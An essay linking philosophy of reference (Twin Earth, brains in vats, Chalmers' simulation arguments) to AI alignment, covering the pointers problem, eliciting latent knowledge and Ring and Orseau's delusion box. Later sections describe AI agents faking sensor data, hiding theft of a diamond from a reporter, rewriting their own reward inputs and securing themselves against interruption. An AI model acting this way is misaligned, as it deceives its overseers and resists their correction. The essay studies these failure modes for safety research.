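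What counts as curing a disease can depend on what the disease turns out to be. Putnam notes that the clear cases of some diseases share only a cluster of symptoms, while those of others, such as tuberculosis, share a cause. Permanently removing every symptom would presumably cure a disease of the first kind. But a drug that removed every sign of tuberculosis and left the bacteria alive would hide the disease without curing it.

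"My daughter" refers to one person through her relation to the speaker. The relation need not be genetic, since people adopt children, but it has to connect the parent with that particular child. If someone secretly replaced her with a perfect duplicate, the parent's wish for "my daughter" to be happy would still be about the missing girl, so the duplicate's happiness would not fulfill it.

### A speaker who lacks the chemistry

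Putnam asks what Archimedes meant by the Greek word for gold. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold available at the time, but a modern laboratory could easily tell it from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong, because by calling it gold he would have been claiming that it had the same hidden structure as ordinary gold, whatever that structure was.

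On a rival view, "gold" means whatever passes the tests of the day. X would then have been gold for Archimedes, and better tests would have changed the word's meaning without revealing a mistake. Nothing that passed every current test could be fake gold. If "protein" had meant whatever registered as protein on the nitrogen test, Sanlu's adulterated formula would have contained as much protein as its test results indicated.

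Putnam replies by supposing that we melt X while Archimedes watches, and it separates into two metals. Archimedes would not know why, but he could see that X behaves unlike everything else he calls gold, and he would eventually conclude that it might not be gold. If somebody then explained the difference in structure, Putnam has no doubt that Archimedes would agree that X is not gold. Archimedes could not have described that difference beforehand, since he had no modern chemistry, but he could have asked whether X was the same metal as the rest of his gold and understood the question.

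This argument depends on what speakers intend. Putnam concedes that Archimedes might have said the experiment didn't matter, because X had the familiar properties of gold and those were enough. Putnam thinks modern English speakers plainly do not use "gold" that way. But in "Water Is and Is Not H₂O" (2020), Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe report that people tend to think the liquid on Twin Earth is water in one sense and not in another.

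Archimedes could in principle have learned the truth about X. Putnam does not think a truth has to be discoverable, though, since some truths may be impossible to verify. If there are infinitely many binary stars, for example, nobody could ever verify it. By the same reasoning, a stone could fail to be a diamond even if nobody could ever show that it wasn't one.

### Wanting whatever plays the role

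Descriptivists believe a word refers to whatever fits a description speakers associate with it. If "water" means the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain, then XYZ is water on Twin Earth, and a visitor from Earth who asks for water and is given XYZ has received what they asked for.

A related defence appeals to narrow content, the part of a thought that depends only on what is inside the thinker. Putnam illustrates the difference between narrow and wide states with jealousy. In the ordinary, wide sense, you can be jealous only of someone who exists, while in a narrow sense you could be jealous of a hallucination. Internalists typically hold that all mental content is narrow, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. This makes some sense for psychology, because Oscar and his counterpart both reach for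 a glass when thirsty, and what they have in common seems enough to explain it. An internalist can add that both want the same thing, namely whatever plays the role of water.

Both views allow that people want more than experiences. A wish for a clear, drinkable liquid is about what is in the glass, so a hallucinated drink would not fulfil it. Likewise, an empty pedestal and a doctored camera would not give the vault's owner a hard, glittering stone. These views disagree with Putnam's only about fakes that fit the whole description.

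Even there they may agree with him. Descriptivists such as Frank Jackson say that the description of water can mention the stuff speakers are acquainted with. For example, XYZ shipped to Earth does not fit the description "whatever has the same underlying nature as the liquid in our lakes". In practice, then, their agreement depends on whether the speaker's description mentions an underlying nature.

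Two-dimensional semantics tries to accommodate both views by giving a sentence two kinds of truth conditions. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) explains them with two ways of considering a world whose lakes contain XYZ. If we suppose that our own world is like this, then water is XYZ. But if we suppose that our lakes contain H₂O and that the world merely could have been like this, then XYZ would not have been water.

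| Sentence | Suppose our lakes really do contain XYZ | Suppose they contain H₂O but could have contained XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| "Water is XYZ" | True | Would still have been false |
| "Water is H₂O" | False | Would still have been true |

The first way of thinking gives a sentence's primary intension, and the second gives its secondary intension. "Water is wet" has the same primary intension for Oscar and his counterpart, roughly that the watery-looking stuff around them is wet. Its secondary intension differs between them, because Oscar's sentence is about H₂O and his counterpart's is about XYZ.

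Even under the compromise, a fake can fail to count as the real thing. Suppose someone brings one bottle of XYZ to Earth. H₂O still plays the role of water there, so the primary intension of "water", carefully stated, also implies that the bottle does not contain water. XYZ would count as water only if it had filled the lakes all along.

Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, reports that philosophers have not settled the dispute between externalists and internalists, and that only a bare majority of philosophers in a 2009 survey described themselves as externalists.

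### Moral Twin Earth

If "water" refers to the hidden nature of the local samples, perhaps "good" refers to a hidden nature that good things share. Some moral realists, notably Richard Boyd, have proposed that moral words refer to the natural properties that causally regulate people's use of them. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment in the early 1990s to show that this view is wrong.

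In their story, a consequentialist theory describes the properties that regulate moral words on Earth, so those properties concern the results of actions. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "good" and "right" to judge actions and decide what to do, but they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than people on Earth. The properties that regulate their moral words fit a non-consequentialist theory, which gives weight to duties regardless of results.

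Suppose an Earthling says it is right to break a promise in order to help a stranger, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it is not. If "right" worked like "water", the two would be referring to different properties, and both could be correct. But Horgan and Timmons think most people would say that the two disagree about what is right. Some defenders of Boyd's approach reply that people can disagree about what to do even if their words refer to different properties. The example still makes it risky to assume that "good" works like "water".

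Externalism is therefore more plausible for the things people want than for the word "good". People can refer to diamonds through samples, but outcomes that people have called good may not fix what "good" refers to in the same way. Some of those outcomes may also have been bad. Rossel's report described Theresienstadt as an acceptable town on the basis of a staged scene, and someone who learned the word "acceptable" from such reports would have learned to apply it to places like Theresienstadt.

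### What a word refers to and what its user cares about

A thirsty visitor to Twin Earth who asks for water will get XYZ. On Putnam's account XYZ is not water, but if it is just as safe and refreshing, the visitor has no reason to mind. The visitor wanted to quench a thirst, and "water" was a convenient word for what usually does that.

Putnam allows for some of this himself. He says that two liquids count as the same if they share their important properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. Structure usually matters most, but someone using XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. Similarly, "jade" covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same unusual texture. A buyer who cares only about that texture can be happy with either.

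An owner who wants the diamond their grandmother wore will not be satisfied with just any diamond, while an engineer who orders diamonds for a drill may need only something hard enough to cut rock. Both use the word "diamond" correctly, so knowing what it refers to is not enough to tell which substitutes they would accept.

One way to find out whether a wish is about a hidden fact is to tell the person everything and ask whether they have what they wanted. The engineer probably wouldn't mind learning that the drill contained another equally hard material. Most people with wedding rings would feel cheated if the gold turned out to be an imitation, though some might care only about the price. Externalism shows that a wish can be about a hidden fact, but to show that a particular wish is, we also need evidence of what the person cares about.

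### Lifelong deception

If surroundings help determine what words refer to, someone who has lived in a false environment since birth may use words for the things in that environment. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam considers brains that have always floated in vats while a computer feeds them experiences. Neither such a brain nor anyone it learned its words from has ever had contact with ordinary trees or vats. Its word "tree" might refer to something in the simulation or in the computer, so its thought "there is a tree in front of me" can be true. But its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false, because its word "vat" does not refer to the vat it is in.

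Chalmers agrees that such a brain would have mostly true beliefs, but he thinks Putnam's argument is inconclusive. Causal contact does not guarantee that a word refers to anything. Early chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought explained burning, and the word had a rich causal history but referred to nothing.

His own argument asks what people should conclude if they found out that they had always lived in a computer simulation, or matrix. He breaks the discovery into three claims:

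- Computation underlies the physical world, much as atoms underlie chairs.
- Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world.
- Human minds are also outside physical space and time, but interact with the physical world.

Each of the three claims would be surprising, but none implies that there are no chairs. Physicists did not conclude that chairs were unreal when they discovered quantum mechanics. Chalmers argues that living in a matrix means that all three claims are true and that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. People who discovered this should conclude that they have sat on real chairs, which are made of bits. In the film *The Matrix*, Neo's real body is bald, but Chalmers thinks Neo is right to believe he has hair, because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair.

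Chalmers thinks that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie physics. In his view, it does not matter how the computer works or why somebody built it, as long as its processes are connected to people's experiences in the right way. The obvious objection is that a simulated chair is not a chair, but Chalmers does not claim that simulations are always real.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers (2024) responds to Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who both reject his claim that objects in a simulation are real. A critic could object that a chair has a shape and a location, and that nothing inside the computer has the right spatial arrangement. Chalmers answers that physicists already take seriously the idea that space arises from something non-spatial.

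His verdict is different for someone who entered the simulation recently. In his example, he was put into one yesterday and seemed to fly to Las Vegas and gamble. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because he is in a laboratory in Tucson and the name, which he learned outside the simulation, still refers to the real city. Nozick's experience machine is a case like this, since people enter it after living in the real world. If they wanted to climb Everest, the machine would not fulfil that wish, because the mountain they had in mind is not inside it.

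Some words don't adapt to their surroundings in this way. Chalmers calls words such as "friend" and "action" semantically neutral, which means that people in different environments mean the same thing by them. A lifelong inhabitant of a matrix who says "I have friends" is right only if some of the other characters really are friends. Those characters might be other people in vats or conscious programs. If none of the characters is conscious, the inhabitant has no friends.

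"Love" is plausibly neutral too. If so, Kagan's businessman would be wrong to think that his family loved him, even if they had deceived him since birth, because "love" would not come to refer to their pretence. "Diamond" is different, since it could come to refer to imitations for someone who had only ever seen imitations.

Chalmers also compares a lifelong matrix with *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero grows up on a stage set among actors. Chalmers thinks Truman's situation is worse because far more of Truman's beliefs are false, whereas most people think the matrix is worse. Truman's furniture is real, but he is wrong about places beyond the set and about the people he trusts.

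### When a word changes its reference

Some people fall between yesterday's captive and the lifelong inhabitant because they have lived with a deception for years. Burge described such cases in 1988, and Paul Boghossian discussed them in "Content and Self-Knowledge" (1989). Somebody takes a sleeping person from Earth to Twin Earth. The next morning the person sees a glass of XYZ and thinks "that's water", which is false. For years the person drinks XYZ, washes in it and talks about it with the neighbours. Many externalists think that the person's word "water" eventually comes to refer to XYZ, so the same thought becomes true. The person never notices the change, and nobody has said exactly how long it takes.

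Boghossian used these slow switches to argue that externalism makes it hard to know one's own thoughts. Suppose the person later learns that such switches happen, but not when. The person has forgotten nothing, but can't say whether last year's thoughts were about water or XYZ, so it seems that the person didn't know at the time either. Some externalists reply that the content of memories changes along with the meanings of words, so remembering does not preserve everything the person knew. Burge later argued that a person can gain the new concept without losing the old one.

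Names sometimes change what they refer to. In "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), Gareth Evans notes that "Madagascar" referred to part of mainland Africa until Marco Polo misunderstood and applied it to the island. Evans also imagines a nurse who accidentally switches two newborn babies. One mother had named her baby Jack, but after the switch everyone calls the other baby Jack. By the time he is a man, the name clearly refers to him.

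The same might happen to "my daughter" if the babies were switched an hour after birth, since nearly everything the parent came to know and love would belong to the child at home. If somebody replaced a ten-year-old with a duplicate, the parent's ten years of memories and hopes would be about the original girl. After another twenty years with the duplicate, "my daughter" might refer to either one, or to neither clearly.

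If a thief replaces only one diamond with a glass copy, the vault's owner could admire the copy for thirty years without making glass part of what "diamond" refers to, because the owner still relies on jewellers who use the word for real diamonds. To change the reference, a thief would have to replace nearly all the diamonds in the owner's community, or move the owner to a community that used the word for something else.

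| | Entered the simulation yesterday | Entered it decades ago | Has always lived in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" refers to | Real water | Simulated water, perhaps as well as real water | Simulated water |
| "I am drinking water" is | False | Probably true | True |
| Wishes formed about the outside world | Unfulfilled | Still unfulfilled | None of this kind |
| "This person is my friend", said of a puppet with no mind, is | False | False | False |

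It would be odd if a kidnapper could undo a loss just by waiting until the victim's words referred to simulated things. Over time, the victim's new beliefs become true and she can form new wishes that the simulation can fulfil, but her old wishes remain unfulfilled. Thirty years with a simulated brother do not fulfil a woman's earlier wish to see her brother again, because she meant her real brother.

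Someone who has always lived in the simulation has no such brother. If the other people there have minds, this person may have everything they ever wanted, and may be no worse off than people outside if welfare depends on satisfying desires. Chalmers also argues that a good life is possible in a simulation. But people can lack a good they never had and never thought to want, as a child born in a prison may lack freedom. Externalism about words can't rule out that contact with the outside world is such a good.

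## Whether such cases show that values reach past human concepts

If people can lack a good they have never thought of, their values may extend further than their concepts do. Faked outcomes can seem to prove it. The argument goes like this:

1. Two outcomes agree on every observation that the people judging them will ever make.
2. Those people would still hate one outcome and welcome the other.
3. So what they value does not depend on their observations alone.
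4. So their values reach past every distinction that humans can draw.

Line 3 follows from the first two. If how much people value a state depended only on the observations it produces, they would value any two states with the same observations equally. A single pair of states with the same observations but different values is enough to refute that. Someone who thinks only experience matters can reject line 2, but the surveys suggest that many people would accept it.

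Line 4 doesn't follow. Let D(s) be the true answers to every question people can ask about s in their own concepts, whether or not they can find the answers. Showing that values reach past human concepts would require two states with the same D but different V. The two states in the vault example have the same O but different D, because the true answer to "Did somebody swap the diamond?" is no in one state and yes in the other.

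The argument therefore also depends on a false premise, that people can understand a difference only if they can detect it. The owner understands "somebody swapped the diamond" even though they can't detect the swap.

Any example that works by description has the same weakness. To get readers to agree that one outcome is worse, a writer has to tell them what is wrong with it, and once they understand that, they can draw the distinction themselves. History doesn't easily supply better examples. In the year 1300, nobody had a concept of the bacteria that made well water harmful, but anyone could have asked whether the water would make the children ill, and that was the difference people cared about.

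### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's influential account of values agrees with line 3. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, and in another there is no genocide. Unless the AI already knows that this difference matters, its pictures probably won't show it, and the person will rank the two worlds about equally.

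Some pictures, most likely taken from news broadcasts, might show mass graves, and the person would rank those worlds low. The AI could then conclude that people mainly want to keep mass graves out of the news. The victims of the hidden genocide do observe it, so line 1 refers only to the people who are judging.

Wentworth explains the mistake with a simplified person who has a world model and chooses the actions with the highest expected value. Let X be all the variables in that model and u(X) the value the person gives them. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them directly. Eyes register light, and the person infers trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person can act only on an estimate of u(X) based on what they have seen, but they want u(X) itself to be high, so an AI that raises the estimate by hiding bad news has not given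 them what they want.

A person can value things they have never thought about. Wentworth compares the world model to a program that works out each part of its answer only when that part is needed. Someone deciding whether to help a neighbour only needs to know how the choice changes u, so they never calculate the happiness of a stranger on another continent, even though it counts towards u. Because none of the person's choices affect such strangers, nobody could learn how much the person cares about them by watching what the person does.

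None of this supports line 4. Wentworth says that he cares about high-level things such as humans and trees, not directly about molecules. On his account, people can care about facts they will never learn, but they do so through concepts they already have, as when someone who knows what a genocide is would prefer the world without the hidden one.

The essay is named for the problem that a latent variable may correspond to nothing in the world. For example, a person might want ghosts to actually be happy, rather than just to believe they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to make happy. An AI that plans with the person's world model will make wrong predictions wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may not contain the variable the person cares about. Wentworth therefore asks which things in the world, or in another world model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what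 "correspond" means.

He thinks some concepts clearly pick out a pattern in the world. Trees occur in many places, and you can learn something about the others by examining one, so an alien with a very different world model could notice the same pattern. The same is presumably true of diamonds. An externalist would add that the owner's word "diamond" already refers to diamonds, regardless of what the owner knows about carbon.

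The ghost case is almost the reverse of what line 4 claims. It shows that humans can have a concept of something that doesn't exist, but leaves open whether human values reach past human concepts.

### Questions with unambiguous answers

Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by asking only for narrow elicitation, which leaves out unfamiliar concepts and ambiguous questions. They accept that important events may occur that humans have no way to ask about.

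Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for people to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. Checking that people are safe should not require unfamiliar concepts. They argue that if it ever becomes unclear whether humans are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong, and the AI doesn't have to resolve the unclear case correctly.

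The overseers want to know why the humans on camera look safe. The expected explanation is that the AI met people's needs, so they went on living ordinary lives, and working sensors recorded them. The AI has to distinguish that history from all the others that would produce the same pictures, but it does not have to describe the others. If someone has replaced the humans using a method nobody could understand, "it happened by chance" would be an acceptable answer, because the overseers would learn from it that the normal explanation is false.

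The cases below test this standard. Some appeared earlier as examples of unusual histories, but here the question is how much the AI may leave unsettled.

| Case | What the AI may leave unsettled | What it must not claim |
|---|---|---|
| A machine in Bob's brain makes him name the capital of France | How the machine works | That he said it because he learned it in school |
| Someone replaces a chair bit by bit within a minute | Whether it is still the same chair | That it looks the same because nothing has happened to it |
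| A poisoner makes the guests at a party ill, and the overseers blame miasma | What miasma really is | That miasma made them ill |
| An AI builds a strawberry from scratch | Whether the object is a strawberry | That it came from a strawberry plant |

The AI might model the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no variable for a chair. Christiano and colleagues still expect it to report that an undisturbed chair is the same one as a minute ago, because that is how the overseers explain why it looks the same.

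Miasma is a harder case than the chair, because the human concept is partly mistaken. Suppose ten guests catch influenza at a party. Christiano and colleagues think that even an AI that knows about viruses should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the clusters of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a bioterrorist instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, they think the AI should say that there was no miasma, because the same pattern of illness has a different cause. They are less confident about these answers than about the chair. They regard the exact answer as a question for philosophy, and would not reject a method of eliciting knowledge for getting it wrong.

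Even a truthful reporter may give the wrong answer to a question as simple as whether the diamond is in the vault. *Is ELK enough?*, a post based on joint work with Alex Flint, Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers a plan that permanently feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the AI had done nothing. After that, the real diamond no longer affects what the predictor has to predict. A predictor that tracks only what it needs could stop tracking the real diamond and reuse the same variable for the diamond in the false data. A reporter that faithfully translated the predictor's account would then answer yes, even if a thief had taken the real diamond.

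The owner could ask instead whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, but this may fail if the plan builds another AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can foresee that the camera will go on showing a diamond but not how that AI will behave, much as a weak chess player facing Magnus Carlsen can predict losing but not the moves. The predictor may therefore never represent the tampering. The owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors, and that question may also fail in other cases.

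The post doesn't claim that such predictors are likely. A commenter objected that an AI can't exploit information it lacks, and the reply was that the part of the system that chooses plans may have information that the predictor lacks. In each case the owner could ask a revealing question in ordinary language, so the difficulty is knowing which question to ask rather than lacking the concepts to ask it.

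### Changes that people cannot recognise

The stronger candidates for line 4 involve changes to the people who judge. Christiano and colleagues do not require an AI to report the machine that picks Bob's random number for him. They treat human ignorance of the machine like human ignorance of the detailed chemistry of neurons. One such nudge hardly matters, but many of them over many years might change what Bob cares about, and under narrow elicitation they would all count as noise.

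Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. The viewer can examine every step of their reasoning and find nothing wrong. A more exotic version replaces the advertisement with a virus that slowly changes a person's values and has few other symptoms.

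People can use narrow elicitation to learn whether the happy humans on camera are alive, but not whether an event they don't understand happened by chance or as part of someone's clever plan.

Harm can also occur without a manipulator. Humans evolved to breathe air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose a slightly different atmosphere has no immediate effect but makes people's thinking go wrong over a long period. If this happens slowly enough, an outside observer might never notice a moment when something was clearly wrong, and might find the eventual consequences too subtle and unfamiliar to judge.

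In an example from the online discussion of the ELK report, somebody replaces a person with a copy whose moral judgements differ slightly because of factors that no human understands. People could not think of an experiment that they were confident would distinguish the copy from the original.

Two things are wrong in this example. First, somebody has taken the original person away. People understand this very well, and requiring a normal history, in which the same person was there yesterday, rules it out. Second, moral judgement has changed, which is a harder problem. If that change happened inside the original person, as with the virus, nobody would have been kidnapped, and people might have no words for what had changed.

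Even then, people could still say that something had influenced them in a way they would object to if they understood it. Christiano and colleagues mention a more ambitious kind of elicitation that would reveal whether this had happened, although they doubt that the methods in their report could achieve it. Describing the influence this way identifies the bad change by how people would react to it, without saying what the change is. Whether this counts as a distinction humans can draw depends partly on how the term is defined. People can state it, but they may understand it only as someone understands "the thing in this locked box" without knowing what is inside.

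Line 4 is therefore more plausible here than in the vault case. People may already care about a difference between two advertisements that they can describe only by referring to what they would judge if they were better informed. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might require concepts that humans do not yet have. If that is right, someone who wants to treat such aliens well today wants something whose details they cannot yet understand.

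### Leaving the judgement to wiser people

Christiano and colleagues propose that people handle what they can't yet understand by choosing someone to decide for them, by default a slightly later version of themselves.

Suppose an AI is considering many possible futures and the many people in them who could take over the decision. One might be the owner tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and another might be the owner tomorrow if it doesn't. The owner asks narrow questions about what happened to each of them, and may prefer, for example, someone who has eaten to someone who has missed a meal. Call the owner's favourite H₁. The AI then predicts whom H₁ would choose from all the people in those futures, and calls that person H₂. It repeats this step many times, then chooses the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

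Each person has to judge only what is close to them, but the chain as a whole can reach conclusions that its first member would not understand. The AI doesn't need to predict those conclusions in detail. Christiano and colleagues want it to keep people safe and acquire resources that people can use once they have worked out what they want. They offer this plan to illustrate why narrow answers might be enough, and do not claim that it is precise or necessarily desirable.

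A chain of decisions can accumulate errors. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of choosing a badly mistaken successor, and that nobody ever corrects such a choice. After a thousand steps, the chance that the chain is still sound is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At one step a day, that takes less than three years. The risk could be much smaller, because later people can notice and undo some of their predecessors' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, since their choices today affect what kind of people they will be tomorrow.

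The comparison with ordinary life seems only partly reassuring, because people don't normally choose tomorrow's self from a huge collection of candidates that an AI has imagined. The most appealing candidate might seem trustworthy without being so. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger and suggest that people might delegate to a probability distribution over candidates, so that less depends on any one of them.

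The advertisement threatens the whole scheme because the person who loves paperclips could become a link in the chain. Christiano and colleagues' response assumes that successful manipulation is rare unless somebody arranges it. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference about which one to watch. If there are a thousand, perhaps 999 of the resulting future selves think a world full of paperclips would be terrible, while one thinks it would be marvellous. An AI that considers all thousand can disregard the exception without knowing how that advertisement works, or even that anyone designed it to manipulate.

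The same method gives the wrong answer about the atmosphere. If people stay sane in only ten of a thousand possible mixtures of gases, most future selves will be insane, and the sane ones will look like the exceptions. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions like those to which humans are adapted. They do not favour whatever would have happened by default, because an adversary may have influenced that too. The AI then has to judge which changes in people's surroundings are dangerous, which Christiano and colleagues hope it can do with fairly simple and cautious reasoning.

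To defend someone against a marketer, the AI must also work out what would have happened if the marketer had made another choice. Christiano and colleagues think this may remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation. It may also be easier for the AI to make future people content than to serve them well. They propose having people in one possible future evaluate a different one, so that the AI can't raise a future's score by pleasing the people who live in it.

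Even if delegation works, it would not settle line 4. Suppose a descendant at the end of the chain condemns something nobody today can conceive of. People's present values might already have covered it, so that they only had to learn the concept, or their values might have changed along the chain. The paperclip enthusiast would also describe the advertisement's effect as learning. To use future verdicts as evidence about present values, we would need a way to tell learning from a change in values, and the difficulty of doing so is what makes subtle manipulation a hard problem.

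### Differences that nobody could ever observe

A critic can also attack line 2 of the argument. If no possible observation could distinguish two outcomes, perhaps there is no difference between them for people to care about. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s held a view of this kind, called verificationism. They thought, roughly, that a claim about the world has meaning only if some possible experience would count for or against it.

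A commenter on the ELK report proposed training the AI to suggest experiments whose results would surprise its overseers. He suspected that this would make all tampering detectable, because beliefs about the world should affect what people expect to experience. The replies gave the example of a fake diamond that only a complicated imaging technique could expose. An owner who did not understand the technique could not interpret the result. The replies also pointed out that suggesting experiments would not help if the AI had killed and replaced the people who were to carry them out.

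In both cases, a possible observation would reveal the difference, but the people involved can't make it or can't understand it, so verificationism does not apply to these replies. The same is true of most of the fakes described so far. Verificationism applies only when every trace is gone, as when the last light from a robbery has escaped into space.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) argues that a fact remains a fact even when no one can check it. He imagines sending a photon into empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon eventually gets too far away to ever affect us again. He thinks it would be silly to conclude that it then stops existing, because that would violate the conservation of energy and nearly every other law of physics.

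Yudkowsky argues that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler theories, does not count against unobservable photons, because a theory's complexity depends on the length of its laws, not the number of things that obey them. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible descriptions of that length, so it should start with a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A rule that photons vanish once they are out of reach would lengthen the description, whereas another billion galaxies that obey the same equations would not.

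He therefore separates the "implied invisible" from the "additional invisible". Laws that people have tested in other ways imply that the photon survives. The claim that a monster ate the photon would be additional and need its own evidence. An owner who watched a robber leave with the diamond can still believe it exists somewhere after every trace has disappeared, because diamonds don't normally vanish. An owner who suspects a perfect swap for no particular reason has no evidence that makes the swap more likely than it was to begin with.

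Unobservable facts can also matter to decisions. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be worth sending a spaceship to found a happy colony so far away that no message could ever return. Someone who cares about the colonists has to believe that they will exist. A commenter on his essay described a sealed box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. The commenter thought this was obviously bad, although nobody outside would ever observe anything.

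*The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), a later essay by Yudkowsky, explains how people can talk about such things. He considers the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake. No experiment will ever test this claim, but he thinks it is meaningful and false. He suggests that people refer to things by following causes and effects in either direction. For example, someone who saw a shipyard can refer to a ship built there, even when the ship can no longer affect anyone at home.

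*This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020) defends a strong verificationism against these essays. It argues that the question of whether the photon "really exists" is meaningless, which is different from claiming that the photon disappears. A map of the world is for predicting experience, and the photon can be on the map without any further claim about what is out there. The post admits that the colony is a tough case. If it is meaningless to say that other people exist, it is unclear how benefiting them could make an action good. The post answers that altruism is difficult to justify on any view, and that everything probably "adds up to normality".

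That answer gives up most of the objection to line 2. If a verificationist would still send the ship and oppose the torture box, then people have preferences about things they will never observe, whatever "exist" means. If the verificationist would stop caring, then by the same reasoning they should stop caring about their neighbours' inner lives, as the post acknowledges, and few people would accept that.

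Most philosophers have abandoned verificationism for other reasons. *Logical Positivism*, a set of online notes on the movement, describes how its members kept revising their principle because each version was too vague, ruled out everything interesting, or let anything through. The notes express doubt that verificationism has any living defenders, but the 2020 post shows that this is a slight exaggeration.

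Some positivists held the milder view that a claim is meaningful if people can build it from terms they can connect to possible experience. "There was a cake in the Sun" passes that test, and so does "somebody swapped the diamond", since people have seen cakes, diamonds and thefts. Even a strict verificationist could care about the copy whose moral judgements differ for reasons nobody understands. The difference has observable consequences, because sooner or later the copy will make a decision that the original would not have made. But people have no way to recognise that decision as the result of the copying.

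## Why rewarding what humans observe favours tampering

A vault owner can care whether the diamond is real even if they will never find out. But if the AI's reward depends only on what the owner observes, the AI gets the same reward for a real diamond as for a fake that looks the same to the owner. Several theoretical results suggest that this kind of reward favours tampering, though each depends on assumptions that can fail.

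### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), ask what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They imagine a device between the agent and the world, called the delusion box. The world produces an observation, the box runs a program on it, and the agent receives the output. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. But the agent chooses the program as part of each action, so it can make the box produce any observation.

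The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable world it might be in. They differ mainly in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself those observations |
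| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself an easily predicted sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the world | Not consistently, because the box hides what it has yet to learn |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward it would get without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, because a working box delivers a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if

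p > pr + (1 − p), or in other words if p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use the box once it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will use it once it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence that the box exists if faking the goal is quicker than reaching it. Each extra step halves the value of reaching the goal. If the real goal is ten steps away and a fake takes one step, the agent will use the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1 in 512.

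This agent has to replace its observations, so, like the prediction-seeking agent, it can no longer observe the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward and leave everything else intact. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that it can still reason and take in information.

In a second set of arguments, Ring and Orseau assume that the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. They consider a special case in which the best possible reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The box guarantees it the maximum reward for as long as it survives, so it only has to survive. If something could interrupt a goal-seeking agent, it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

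Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", because they do not prove all of them rigorously. According to *Delusion Box*, an online encyclopedia entry, Yudkowsky had argued before their paper that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

### Goals about pixels and goals about strawberries

Three of these agents use the box because their goals concern their own inputs. It is hard to give a learning system any other kind of goal. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines a teacher who shows an AI various objects through a webcam and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The teacher's label refers to the object that caused the image, but the AI could learn that the image itself is what counts. If people want the AI to cure cancer and show it healthy patients, it could likewise learn that the images of the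 patients are what count.

A sensory goal is about what an AI's sensors show, such as a picture of a strawberry, while a causal goal is about the strawberry itself. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes how easily an AI with a sensory goal could cheat. If its goal is to see images of gloves, it can put a realistic monitor in front of its webcam and display gloves on it.

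The same article traces the events that lead to a label. A farm grows a strawberry, one user puts it on a pedestal, and a second user sees it and classifies it. The AI could learn a goal about any of these events. In ordinary training they all occur together, so the labels don't show which one the teacher meant. An AI whose goal is that the second user says "strawberry" would do as well in training as one with the intended goal, and might later achieve its goal by fooling that user.

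Adding fake strawberries to the training examples would help only if the teacher can recognise them. If a plastic strawberry fools the teacher, the teacher will label it a strawberry. The sensory goal then fits the labels better than the causal one, so training on such examples would push the AI away from what the teacher meant.

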